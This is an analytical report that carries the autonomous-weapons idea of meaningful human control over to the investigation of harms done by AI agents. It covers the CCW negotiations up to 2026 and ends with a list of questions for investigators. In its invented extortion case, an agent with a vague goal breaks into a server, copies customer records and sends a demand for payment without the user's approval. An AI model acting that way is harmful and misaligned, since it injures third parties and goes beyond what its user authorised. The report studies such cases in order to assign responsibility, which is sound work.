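# Meaningful human control: from autonomous weapons to operations delegated to AI agents

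## Where the idea comes from and what it is asked to settle

Meaningful human control is a phrase from the international debate on autonomous weapons. It means human control over the use of a system that is substantial, not merely formal, and campaigners, diplomats and lawyers have argued since 2013 about what such control requires. A related problem has come up outside war with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little or no instruction between the steps. If a person starts an agent and it then defrauds somebody or breaks into a network, an investigator has to determine how far the person directed what happened. The weapons debate is a natural place to look for criteria, but it is less clear that they will work here, because the people who developed them were considering a different decision.

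### Autonomous weapons and the treaty that covers them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, the operator of a remote-controlled drone may make every decision about targets, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

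Armies had weapons of roughly this sort long before the current wave of AI. In a briefing for diplomats in May 2014, the British campaign group Article 36 described sensor-fused munitions. A commander fires one over a patch of ground, its sensors search the patch for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. The commander picks the place and time but cannot control what the weapon hits there after launch. A tractor or a school bus might give off the right heat. The same uncertainty is central to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes that users of these weapons likely will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

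States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree over whether these weapons need their own protocol. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* draws the usual conclusion that a deal under this rule will probably contain only the minimum that every party accepts.

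The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the body that negotiates on these weapons, states that a weapon is still autonomous when a person has told it what kind of thing to look for. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair refined the point at the group's closing session in September 2026. Personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group of targets themselves, but those who specify a category and leave the system to determine which members of it to attack are still using an autonomous weapon.

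### A phrase coined against a British promise

Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in response to British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note suggested otherwise. It described an unmanned aircraft that finds a possible target and reports to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" further, and would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

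Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the minister's promise of human control with the doctrine and argued that the promise excluded very little. Nobody envisages a weapon that runs without a human setting some parameters of its mission. If setting parameters counts as control, every weapon anyone is likely to build is under human control, and the promise committed the government to nothing. The paper therefore added the word "meaningful" and called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Article 36 released the paper on 23 April, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013).

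Article 36 also disagreed with the doctrine note about what legal judgement is. The ministry had treated proportionality (the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage) as a problem that would be difficult for a machine to solve, perhaps for another fifteen years. Article 36 replied that proportionality has no solution of that kind, because the law sets no point at which harm becomes excessive. It requires a person to weigh the harm against the advantage and take responsibility for that judgement. Better software would not remove this objection, so it has held up better than arguments based on what machines cannot yet do.

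The phrase "human control" was in use before "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds the shorter phrase in a 2010 statement by arms-control experts and a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, and credits Article 36 with the longer one. In UNIDIR's reading, the longer phrase drew attention to the quality of the control, while the older talk of a human "in the loop" was ambiguous. UNIDIR also noted that the phrase implicitly makes humans responsible for the decision behind each attack. This implication about responsibility attracted less comment at the time than the emphasis on quality, but it is the one an investigator needs.

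Two premises lie underneath. Article 36 stated them most clearly in a background paper of April 2016 by its managing partner, Richard Moyes:

1. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

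The first premise is nearly uncontested. Article 36 remarked in its 2014 briefing that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roams at will and kills without reporting back to anyone. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Its 2014 version used the hypothetical example of a person who presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon would not fire without this person, but the machine has in effect already determined the outcome, so neither human presence nor human action is enough to prove control.

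The premises establish a minimum level of human control but leave open how much more is enough. Article 36 openly acknowledged this. In the 2016 paper, the word "meaningful" mainly signals that someone still has to define the necessary control, and Moyes added that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave it just as undefined.

### Thirteen years of talks

CCW parties held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. UNIDIR reported that many states there welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others thought the concept needed more work. In 2016 the treaty's Fifth Review Conference created a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (United Nations, 2025). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. By 2023 the experts could agree that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration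 and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Late that year the parties gave the group the more ambitious task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

The group spent thirty days in formal meetings on this over three years, working from a draft that its Dutch chair revised during the talks. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though some accounts give 5 September because the chair had stopped the clock and delegates finished in the small hours. The report defines the weapons and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others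 insisted on changes at the end. These removed references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* found that the United States wanted flexibility, particularly in the passages on human judgement. The word "meaningful" seems to have lost support as well. Türkiye and the United States both described the text's provisions as covering control and human judgement, without using the word, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

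A few days later, governments set out what they wanted next at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' machine transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control matters for compliance with the law but held that each state should choose its own forms of control. Britain had taken a similar line on new rules in 2013, when its ministers called existing humanitarian law sufficient. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges between states about their practice. India also wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. China said only that it hoped for a mandate everyone could accept. Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing and, like South Africa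 and Panama, called for negotiations. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations at that point. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but the treaty works by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out campaigners' request for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. The parties instead agreed to two more years of expert work, in 2027 and 2028, after which the expert group will recommend what legal form an instrument should take. Some delegations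 rejected the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding treaty remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Anews reported that it also reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

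No treaty sets a rule on meaningful human control, so anyone who borrows criteria from this debate is relying on arguments and one non-binding consensus text.

### From permitting a use to attributing a harm

When the idea is applied to AI agents, it has to settle a different question, which is a bigger difficulty than the lack of a treaty. In this report, a delegated operation is a multi-step activity that a person starts and an AI agent largely carries out, and the user is the person or group that gives the agent its task. People ask about human control of a weapon before it is used. A government reviewing a new system, or a commander about to use one, wants to know whether enough control will remain for the use to be permissible, and if not, the weapon should not be used in that way. When an agent is misused, people mostly ask about control afterwards, once money is gone or records have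 leaked. An investigator must then decide whether a person directed the harm, the agent departed from its instructions, or both.

Deciding what to permit and investigating what went wrong can overlap. A company that hosts agents may discover an operation halfway through and have to decide whether to stop it. The weapons debate has also always had an interest in accountability. Article 36's 2016 paper says that an inquiry into a bad outcome would probably begin with the human decision to activate the weapon, but that the fault might lie in malfunctioning technology or wrong information about the surroundings. This passage is only a few lines long, and it is the closest the group's early papers come to the investigator's problem. The rest of their discussion is about what to permit.

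With this change of purpose, a finding of human control starts to count against the person concerned, because more control makes a weapon more acceptable but a criminal user more responsible. An armed force under scrutiny therefore has every reason to show that its officers understood and decided, and to keep the records that prove it, while a suspect has reason to show that the agent did everything. A suspect who plans ahead might give the agent deliberately vague instructions for that purpose.

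A finding of too little control also has different consequences in the two settings. It is a reason to forbid the use of a weapon, but it cannot simply lead to acquittal for a crime that has already happened. Somebody still started the operation, and letting an agent loose on other people's systems without any means of supervising it may be a wrong in itself. In the weapons debate, the ignorance of Article 36's person at the fire button is grounds for condemning the arrangement, but a user who sets up a fraud and then clicks "yes" to every step without reading is hardly less guilty for not reading.

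An invented case shows how hard the line is to draw. A user gives an agent a list of twelve companies and access to an email account, types "get money from these companies", and goes to bed. By morning, without any further approval from the user, the agent has found an unprotected server at one of the companies, copied its customer records and sent a message demanding payment to keep them private.

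Those five words are compatible with all three findings. If the twelve companies are customers with overdue invoices, and the user has had the agent write polite reminders for months, then the agent probably departed from its instructions, although a cautious person would have worded them better. If the user spent the previous evening asking the agent which of the twelve had weak security and what firms of that size usually pay to keep a leak quiet, then the user directed the extortion without ever using the word. If the user wanted the agent to send invoices for work that nobody had done, and the agent moved on to theft and threats without being told to when the companies did not pay, then the user directed a fraud and the agent went beyond it. An honest report of that third case would have to include both facts.

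The instruction specifies a goal but not the means, and the crime lies in the means, so a debt collector and an extortionist could type the same sentence. Weapons seldom raise the problem in this form. Someone who fires a sensor-fused munition intends it to destroy something, and the uncertainty is about what it will hit. With an AI agent, it may be clear whom the agent will approach but very unclear whether the person who instructed it intended any harm.

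The list of companies also counts differently in the two inquiries. In the terms of the weapons debate, it is a parameter, and Article 36 originally complained that setting parameters is too little control to make an attack acceptable. But an operation that is autonomous by every definition drafted in Geneva can still be the user's own doing. To someone investigating an extortion, the user's choice of victims is serious evidence that it was, and with a few other facts it might be enough.

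A finding that the agent departed from its instructions does not end an inquiry either. Article 36 warned in 2016 against treating machines as legal agents, and cited the international lawyer Marco Sassòli's view that humanitarian law addresses only human beings. The point applies at least as well to an AI agent with an email account, since nobody can fine or imprison it. If the agent went beyond what the user meant, investigators still have to consider the user who released it with such a loose instruction, and the provider, the company that develops or hosts the model behind it.

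## The criteria proposed for weapons and the objection that they are vague

To decide how far the user in the extortion case directed what happened, an investigator needs criteria more specific than the word "meaningful". Moyes offered a set in the paper that Article 36 brought to Geneva in April 2016. The two premises with which he began establish only a minimum, so he went on to divide human control into four elements:

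- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with some possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion briefing by Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff, gives the same list in more detail. They offered the elements as working tools and did not claim that the list was complete.

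### What each element requires

A technology is predictable if people can expect it to respond in certain ways. It is reliable if it seldom fails and its failures do not cause the results its users want to avoid. It is transparent if the people who use it can understand how it works. For transparency, Roff and Moyes also want an operator to be able to question the system about its goals, subgoals and reasoning, through an interface designed "for the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab".

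Subgoals matter a good deal with AI agents. In the extortion case, the user typed a single goal and the agent worked out the steps itself. A system that met Roff and Moyes's standard would have let the user inspect those steps. An investigator would want to know whether the system allowed this and whether the user would have looked.

Article 36's information criterion requires a commander to know what the attack is for and which consequences it should avoid. The commander must also know which objects the weapon's sensors will treat as targets, since these may differ from the intended ones, and how the weapon will strike them, for example with a heavy explosive that scatters fragments or a projectile that hits one narrow point. The commander must also know something about the place, including whether civilians are there.

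Moyes regarded predictability as a feature of a machine in a particular setting more than of the machine alone. He concluded that if two environments are equally complex, a weapon that searches a larger area or runs for longer is under less human control. But a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land. Time matters because people and vehicles come and go, and the commander's intention may change after launch. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to area is probably the range of accounts and computer systems it can reach. In the extortion case, the user handed over only an email account, but the agent got into another company's server, so what the user provided was a poor guide to what the agent could reach.

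The information may come from many people and systems, but Moyes held that it has to come together at some point in one informed judgement. In a criminal group, one member may pick the victims, another configure the agent and a third collect the money, so that perhaps nobody has all the information. Read strictly, Moyes's requirement would then not be met, which is a strange result given that the members planned the operation together. An armed force can fix such a gap by making one officer responsible for assembling the information, but an investigator has to take the group's division of labour as it was and may need to ask what the members knew between them.

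The element of timely judgement requires a human to activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still accurate. Because information goes out of date, a system that runs for a long time may also need some means for a person to stop it. Roff and Moyes accepted that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process might intervene where a machine acts faster than people can. They insisted only that certain people be able to act, and be identifiable afterwards if they fail to.

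This flexibility causes some problems outside the armed forces. If a provider's software detects a fraud and suspends the account, that would be timely intervention by another system, as Roff and Moyes allow. But because the provider intervened, the suspension is little evidence of how much control the user had. In a military hierarchy, the people who launch a weapon and the people who can stop it are normally on the same side, so there was little reason for the 2016 papers to distinguish between them.

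Moyes argues that accountability has to cover both the commander of an attack and the organisations that produce the technology and the information. For Roff and Moyes, accountability locates responsibility with particular people after the event and influences what people do beforehand, because they know they will face consequences. Sanctions should match the severity of the harm and the nature of the wrongdoing, whether intentional or inadvertent.

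Before a weapon is used, a reviewer can check whether rules, records and a responsible officer are in place. An investigator cannot treat accountability as evidence of control without circular reasoning, because the investigation is meant to find out who should answer for the harm. The investigator can still use the factual part of this element, which is whether anything connects an identifiable person to the task. Philosophers have since proposed a more exact condition, called tracing, which requires that some human understood the system and can rightly be held answerable for what it did.

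Moyes described the four elements as cumulative. Each contributes to the overall extent of control, and each has its own test of sufficiency. He did not say what threshold any element should meet, or how far strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

### Before, during and after

Roff and Moyes also divide human control into three layers over time, named with Latin terms from the law of war. The layer before use (*ante bellum*) covers design, development, acquisition and training. A weapon is predictable only in circumstances that somebody understands, so its makers should supply guidance and limits on where to use it. Roff and Moyes doubted that developers would do this unprompted, and wanted outsiders to expect them to build control in. The layer during use (*in bello*) covers human control over attacks, though how much activity counts as one attack is disputed. The layer after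 use (*post bellum*) consists of the systems of accountability.

In this account, each layer affects the others, so fully remedying a lack of control during use requires looking at the design that preceded it and the accountability that follows.

For a delegated operation, this is among the most useful ideas in the early papers. The user may have done nothing while the agent was running, which is the period an investigator will naturally examine first. The user may have made every decision earlier, when choosing an agent with few safeguards, giving it accounts and permissions, and wording the task. A user who spends a week preparing an agent and then leaves it alone for a night has exercised considerable control in the first layer. The provider also controls much of that layer, because it trained the model and decided what it would refuse, so evidence from this period can point to either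 the user or the provider.

### What the diplomats wrote down

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts proposed its own criteria in the rolling text of 18 December 2025. The text's description of the weapon matches the definition given earlier. A system still meets that description if a human has set the target's parameters, or if it is used only to damage objects or injure people.

At the closing session in September 2026, the chair explained how to read the revised version of this passage. According to the United Nations' machine transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern all of it, that a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and that the group had considered proposals to define systems in those terms but had not adopted them. On this approach, whether a system counts as autonomous does not depend on how a person uses it on a given day. An AI agent that can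 work unattended would be just as autonomous if its user checked every message as if its user went to bed, so an investigator could not use the definition to tell those two users apart.

The draft deals with human control separately. It says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law, and then lists measures by which states should ensure it. In shortened form:

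- Measure A: operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations.
- Measure B: make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Measure C: make sure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
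- Measure D: make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Measure E: confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Measure B turns Moyes's rule about area and time into limits that a commander could write into an order, and adds the type and number of targets. Measure D corresponds to his criterion of potential for intervention. Measure C has no direct counterpart in the four elements. Roff and Moyes considered the case in which the user's goal changes and the system has to follow it. Measure C covers the reverse, in which the system changes the mission, possibly without the human's agreement. This is probably the more troubling case with AI agents, and it happened in the version of the extortion story where an agent sent to collect on false invoices moved on to theft.

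Elsewhere, the draft says that states should test the weapons in realistic simulations, train the people who use them, provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It also says that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. All of this was provisional, since the group treated no part of the draft as agreed until the whole was agreed.

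### What changed by September 2026

The December draft did not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability by name, but a new draft did by July 2026. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph that required all four in the operation and functioning of the weapons. The new draft had also dropped measure E's restriction to military objects. The ICRC wanted the restriction back, limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers can temporarily become a lawful target, but it may have returned to ordinary service by the time the weapon strikes, which illustrates what Moyes meant by information that goes out of date.

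The other four measures were still in the draft when the final session began. In a statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch listed them and asked states to keep them. Under that draft, only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters.

Two days later the chair circulated a revision. His explanation is in another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. He had also changed a requirement to ensure that people understand something into one to ensure that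 it can be understood, because he said the first was difficult to do.

An investigator should notice whether a rule requires that people understand a system or only that they can understand it, because the first concerns what someone knew and the second what they could have found out. Many legal systems treat a person who knew what would happen more severely than one who failed to find out. The weaker wording seems to have lasted. When the chair presented the adopted report the following week, he described its risk measures as resting on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood".

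The chair's revision of 3 September kept the disputed technical terms and explained them, although some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in humanitarian law. Negotiators removed the terms in the final talks. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text also dropped references to design and development, the stage at which Roff and Moyes wanted control to begin. The chair still spoke of measures at various stages of a weapon's life cycle.

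Deleting some of the words may have changed little. The December draft prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it is hard to see how anyone could anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had similarly argued that an adequate understanding of a system's effects depends on its predictability and reliability. Traceability is harder to infer from the prohibition. Without a record of what a system did and on whose instructions, nobody can check afterwards whether the other criteria were met, so an investigator should keep traceability as a criterion regardless of what the diplomats decided.

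What happened to measure C is less clear. At the closing session, hours before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the paragraph on mission parameters not to preclude autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, while Italy said that the report contained measures which "concretely translate these concepts". The December version is a draft, so anyone citing a measure as agreed should check it against the adopted report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

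States also disagreed about what the adopted text does. Türkiye read it most restrictively. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also held that the word "must" only restates obligations that a given state already has. The United States praised the paragraphs for explaining how control and human judgement relate to each other and to the law. Italy said that humans could exercise both "directly or indirectly". Austria found the result well below its expectations.

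The text does not bind anyone, so the dispute over its legal effect matters less to an investigator of civilian misuse than to an army. The drafts list facts that governments with very different interests thought relevant to human control. The list is useful, but it is not a basis for concluding that somebody broke a rule.

### Judgement in place of control

The United States has had its own standard since 2012. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the people who command or operate an autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. Citing the version of 25 January 2023, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

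Someone can have judgement without control, or control without judgement, though people often treat the two terms as interchangeable. An officer who thinks hard about an attack and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has little control afterwards. A supervisor with a working stop button has control, but exercises no judgement if they never consider whether to press it. Both cases arise easily with AI agents. One user might read and approve a detailed plan for a fraudulent mailing, then have no way to retrieve the messages. Another might have a screen that shows every step and a button to halt the agent, but spend the afternoon on something else.

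The first of these users is more culpable, although the second had more power over the agent while it was running. In a criminal inquiry, evidence of judgement will therefore often count for more than evidence of control, because judgement is closer to intention. Evidence of control still helps to show what a person could have prevented. An investigator should record judgement and control separately, which the phrase "meaningful human control" does not encourage.

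The wording of the 2026 report moved towards the American standard. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control", but Türkiye and the United States afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment", where it modifies only "judgment". A reader could take this phrase to mean that some of the control may come from the machine's own mechanisms, as long as a human has exercised judgment. The difference is easy to overstate, however, since Human Rights Watch still reads the report as affirming human control.

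"Appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", and in practice the directive lets the department that uses the weapons decide what is appropriate. That may suit an armed force with its own reviews and discipline, but a suspect allowed to assess his own conduct by the same standard would presumably find his level of judgement appropriate.

### The charge of vagueness and Article 36's reply

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out early, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), that "meaningful human control" had no agreed meaning. They also warned against defining it by an ideal of control that soldiers have rarely had over any weapon. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, could not predict with much confidence where an unguided bomb would land. A standard that those crews would fail applies to weapons in general, and people who adopt it should say so.

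In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Rebecca Crootof objected that the phrase was popular because it was imprecise. States had not agreed on what it required, but all could support it because each could supply its own meaning. She was also concerned about how a vague new principle would fit with humanitarian law, which already contains fairly demanding rules. She proposed treating those rules as a floor, so that no interpretation of meaningful human control could require less than they do.

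Moyes replied for Article 36 that the alternative adjectives are just as undefined. He preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context; because it comes from a principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" concern results; and because it suggests something human rather than administrative. He also suspected that some of the objections came from government representatives who disliked a formula that governments had not invented. But he did not want the argument to depend on the adjective, and urged states to move on to defining the elements of control.

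The negotiations since then have largely proved him right about adjectives, as none of the words proposed was sufficient by itself. After the expert group tried "context-appropriate", the chair had to ask states which features of the context should determine the amount and timing of control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He also asked whether using the term meant accepting that humans could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. In September 2026 the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them unhelpfully ambiguous, though lawyers could also dispute what is material. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" from the provision on modified weapons because it would permit too much.

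The proposed criteria also overlap more than the complaint of vagueness suggests. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the action is lawful; and the design, testing and training make effective control possible. This is close to Moyes's list, although the two lists came from very different starting points, one a campaign and the other a Washington think tank. *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, called the diplomats' rolling text a good summary of the obligations needed to preserve meaningful human control. People who disagree about autonomous weapons mostly agree about which facts bear on control but differ on how much of each is enough.

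### Whether an open term can decide a case

Article 36 offered the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to structure a discussion, and an open term suits that purpose. Delegations that would have rejected any definition in 2014 could still discuss what one should contain. An investigator, however, cannot wait for two more years of expert work and must reach an answer about one person, who has an interest in a different answer.

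A vague term can still be usable. Courts regularly decide whether someone took reasonable care, although "reasonable" is hardly more precise than "meaningful". They can do so because earlier decisions show how the term was applied in similar circumstances, and because they have the authority to settle the dispute. Meaningful human control has no comparable body of decisions and no institution with that authority.

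Meaningful human control does have clear cases. A person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is not in control, and almost everyone in the debate would accept that a person who chooses the target, understands the weapon and watches it until it strikes is in control. Operations that closely resemble either case are easy to classify. The ones in between are hard to classify, and AI agents produce many of them.

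In one version of the extortion case, the user had used the agent for months to send polite reminders. On the technology element, the agent had been predictable until that night. The user knew the intended outcome and who the companies were, but did not know that one of them had an unprotected server. The user made one decision, in the evening, and could have stopped the agent at any time before morning by staying awake. The email account was in the user's name.

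Two investigators could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about whether the user had meaningful control. One might say that a single vague instruction followed by eight hours of sleep is too little to count. The other might say that the user exercised control by choosing the companies and the tool and by deciding not to watch. Moyes gave the elements no weights, so nothing in his paper shows that either investigator is wrong. Even if they reached a verdict, it would not help much, because "no meaningful human control" would be true of an honest creditor with a careless prompt and possibly also of an extortionist who took care to know as little as possible.

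The facts they agreed on are more useful than the verdict. Asking about context would establish whether the user had asked which companies had weak security, which separates the creditor from the extortionist. Asking about changed parameters would establish whether the agent moved from sending invoices to making threats without anyone's agreement. So the criteria can help an investigator a good deal if each leads to a finding of fact and the investigator does not try to add the findings up into a degree of control.

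Breaking the term into measures still leaves some vagueness. The December draft refers to effects that people can "adequately" anticipate, parameters that the system does not "significantly" modify and deactivation in a "timely" manner. But these words are often easier to apply than the term as a whole. Whether a stop would have been timely depends mainly on when somebody could have given the command and when the harm occurred, and logs may record both. "Adequately" is harder to apply because it requires a view about how much a person ought to foresee.

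A further reason for restraint is that a suspect may lose their liberty under a test that nobody could have explained to them in advance, whereas the main harm of a vague standard for weapons is that states keep a lot of discretion. Criminal law generally has to set out beforehand what it forbids. It already has tests for fraud, extortion and unauthorised access, and these should decide guilt. Crootof's idea of a floor applies quite well here. A finding that the user had little control over the agent should not reduce what those laws already require of people who start harmful operations.

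### Questions to ask of a delegated operation

The list below turns the criteria into questions, starting with Article 36's elements, then the measures in the December draft, and finally the American standard. Two criteria that cover the same fact share a question.

1. Predictability: given what the user had seen the agent do before, what would they have expected it to do with this task and these tools?
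2. Reliability: did a malfunction or an outsider's interference cause the harmful step, and what did the agent do when something failed?
3. Transparency: could the user see the subgoals that the agent had formed, in terms they could follow?
4. Information about the outcome: what result did the user want, and is there any sign of a result they wanted to avoid?
5. Information about the technology: what did the user know about the agent's abilities, accounts and permissions?
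6. Information about the context: what did the user know about the people and computer systems that the agent would reach?
7. Timely judgement: when did a person last make a decision about the operation, and were the facts behind it still true when the harm occurred?
8. Intervention and deactivation: who could have stopped the agent before the harm, by what means, and did they know that there was something to stop?
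9. Accountability and traceability: which records connect an identifiable person to the task, and did anyone try to avoid creating them?
10. Legal assessment within a chain of command: who gave instructions to whom, and did any of them consider whether the operation was lawful?
11. Limits on scale: what limits applied to the agent's targets, running time and number of actions, and who set them?
12. Changes to the mission: did the agent change its targets, methods or aim, and did a person agree to the change?
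13. Permitted targets: whom or what did the user tell the agent to leave alone?
14. Human judgement: did anyone weigh the likely harm before the operation went ahead, or did they only allow the next step?

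## Choosing the stretch of activity to judge

Many of these questions have no definite answer until the investigator decides what stretch of activity to judge. In the extortion case, the agent broke into a server, copied records and sent a demand, all without the user's approval. An investigator who judges each act separately will find that the user decided nothing, while one who judges the whole night will find that the user started the activity and chose the companies. Both descriptions are accurate, so choosing between them can decide the case before anyone has weighed the evidence.

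The weapons debate has the same difficulty. States have suggested keeping human control over weapons, their critical functions, attacks, the targeting process and the final decision to use force (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force*, UNIDIR, 2020). A person may have much control over one of these and hardly any over another.

### The attack, and how it can grow

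In its 2016 paper, Article 36 defended its call for control over individual attacks with an argument about how humanitarian law works:

1. The law gives duties to people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must verify the target, choose the means and call the attack off in certain circumstances.
2. The duties concern a specific military objective at a specific time, because whether striking something offers a military advantage depends on the circumstances.
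3. A human must therefore make a legal judgement about each attack and have some means of acting on it. A machine may not move from one attack to the next, or set its own military objective, without that judgement.
4. The limits of an "attack" are flexible. One attack may include several strikes on several objects.
5. A weapon that can find and strike many targets over a long period tempts its users to call everything it does one attack.
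6. A single early judgement, based on broad expectations, then covers many separate acts, some of which would be unlawful if anyone judged them individually.

The paper illustrates the problem with a group of fighting vehicles. Treating strikes on all the vehicles as one attack may be reasonable if they are close together in an area the commander knows about. As the group spreads out, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle, and at some point the legal assessment is no longer reasonable. Article 36 admitted that the law does not specify that point. It could say only that assessments covering a shorter time and a narrower area protect civilians better, and that a requirement of human control should push states towards them.

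The argument shows more clearly that the unit should not grow than how large it should have been to begin with.

Some military lawyers would start with a larger stretch of activity. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, holds that commanders usually settle precautions for civilians when they plan an overall attack, not at the tactical level. On this view, a judgement at the planning stage is enough if the planning assumption remains valid throughout the weapon's deployment. An assumption that no civilians are present may hold for a week in the open desert but perhaps not for an hour in a town, so for long operations in busy places this view may require fresh judgements almost as often as Article 36 does. It also leaves open who would notice that the assumption had failed.

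### Control spread over a targeting cycle

A different objection is that armed forces do not exercise control at the moment of attack. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and looks for an answer in how armed forces already operate. Her main example appears in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an earlier post adapted from the same work.

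An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a list of recommended weapons. The pilot flies to where a GPS-guided bomb can reach those coordinates. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot usually doesn't see the compound, and never gathers intelligence about it or does any legal analysis.

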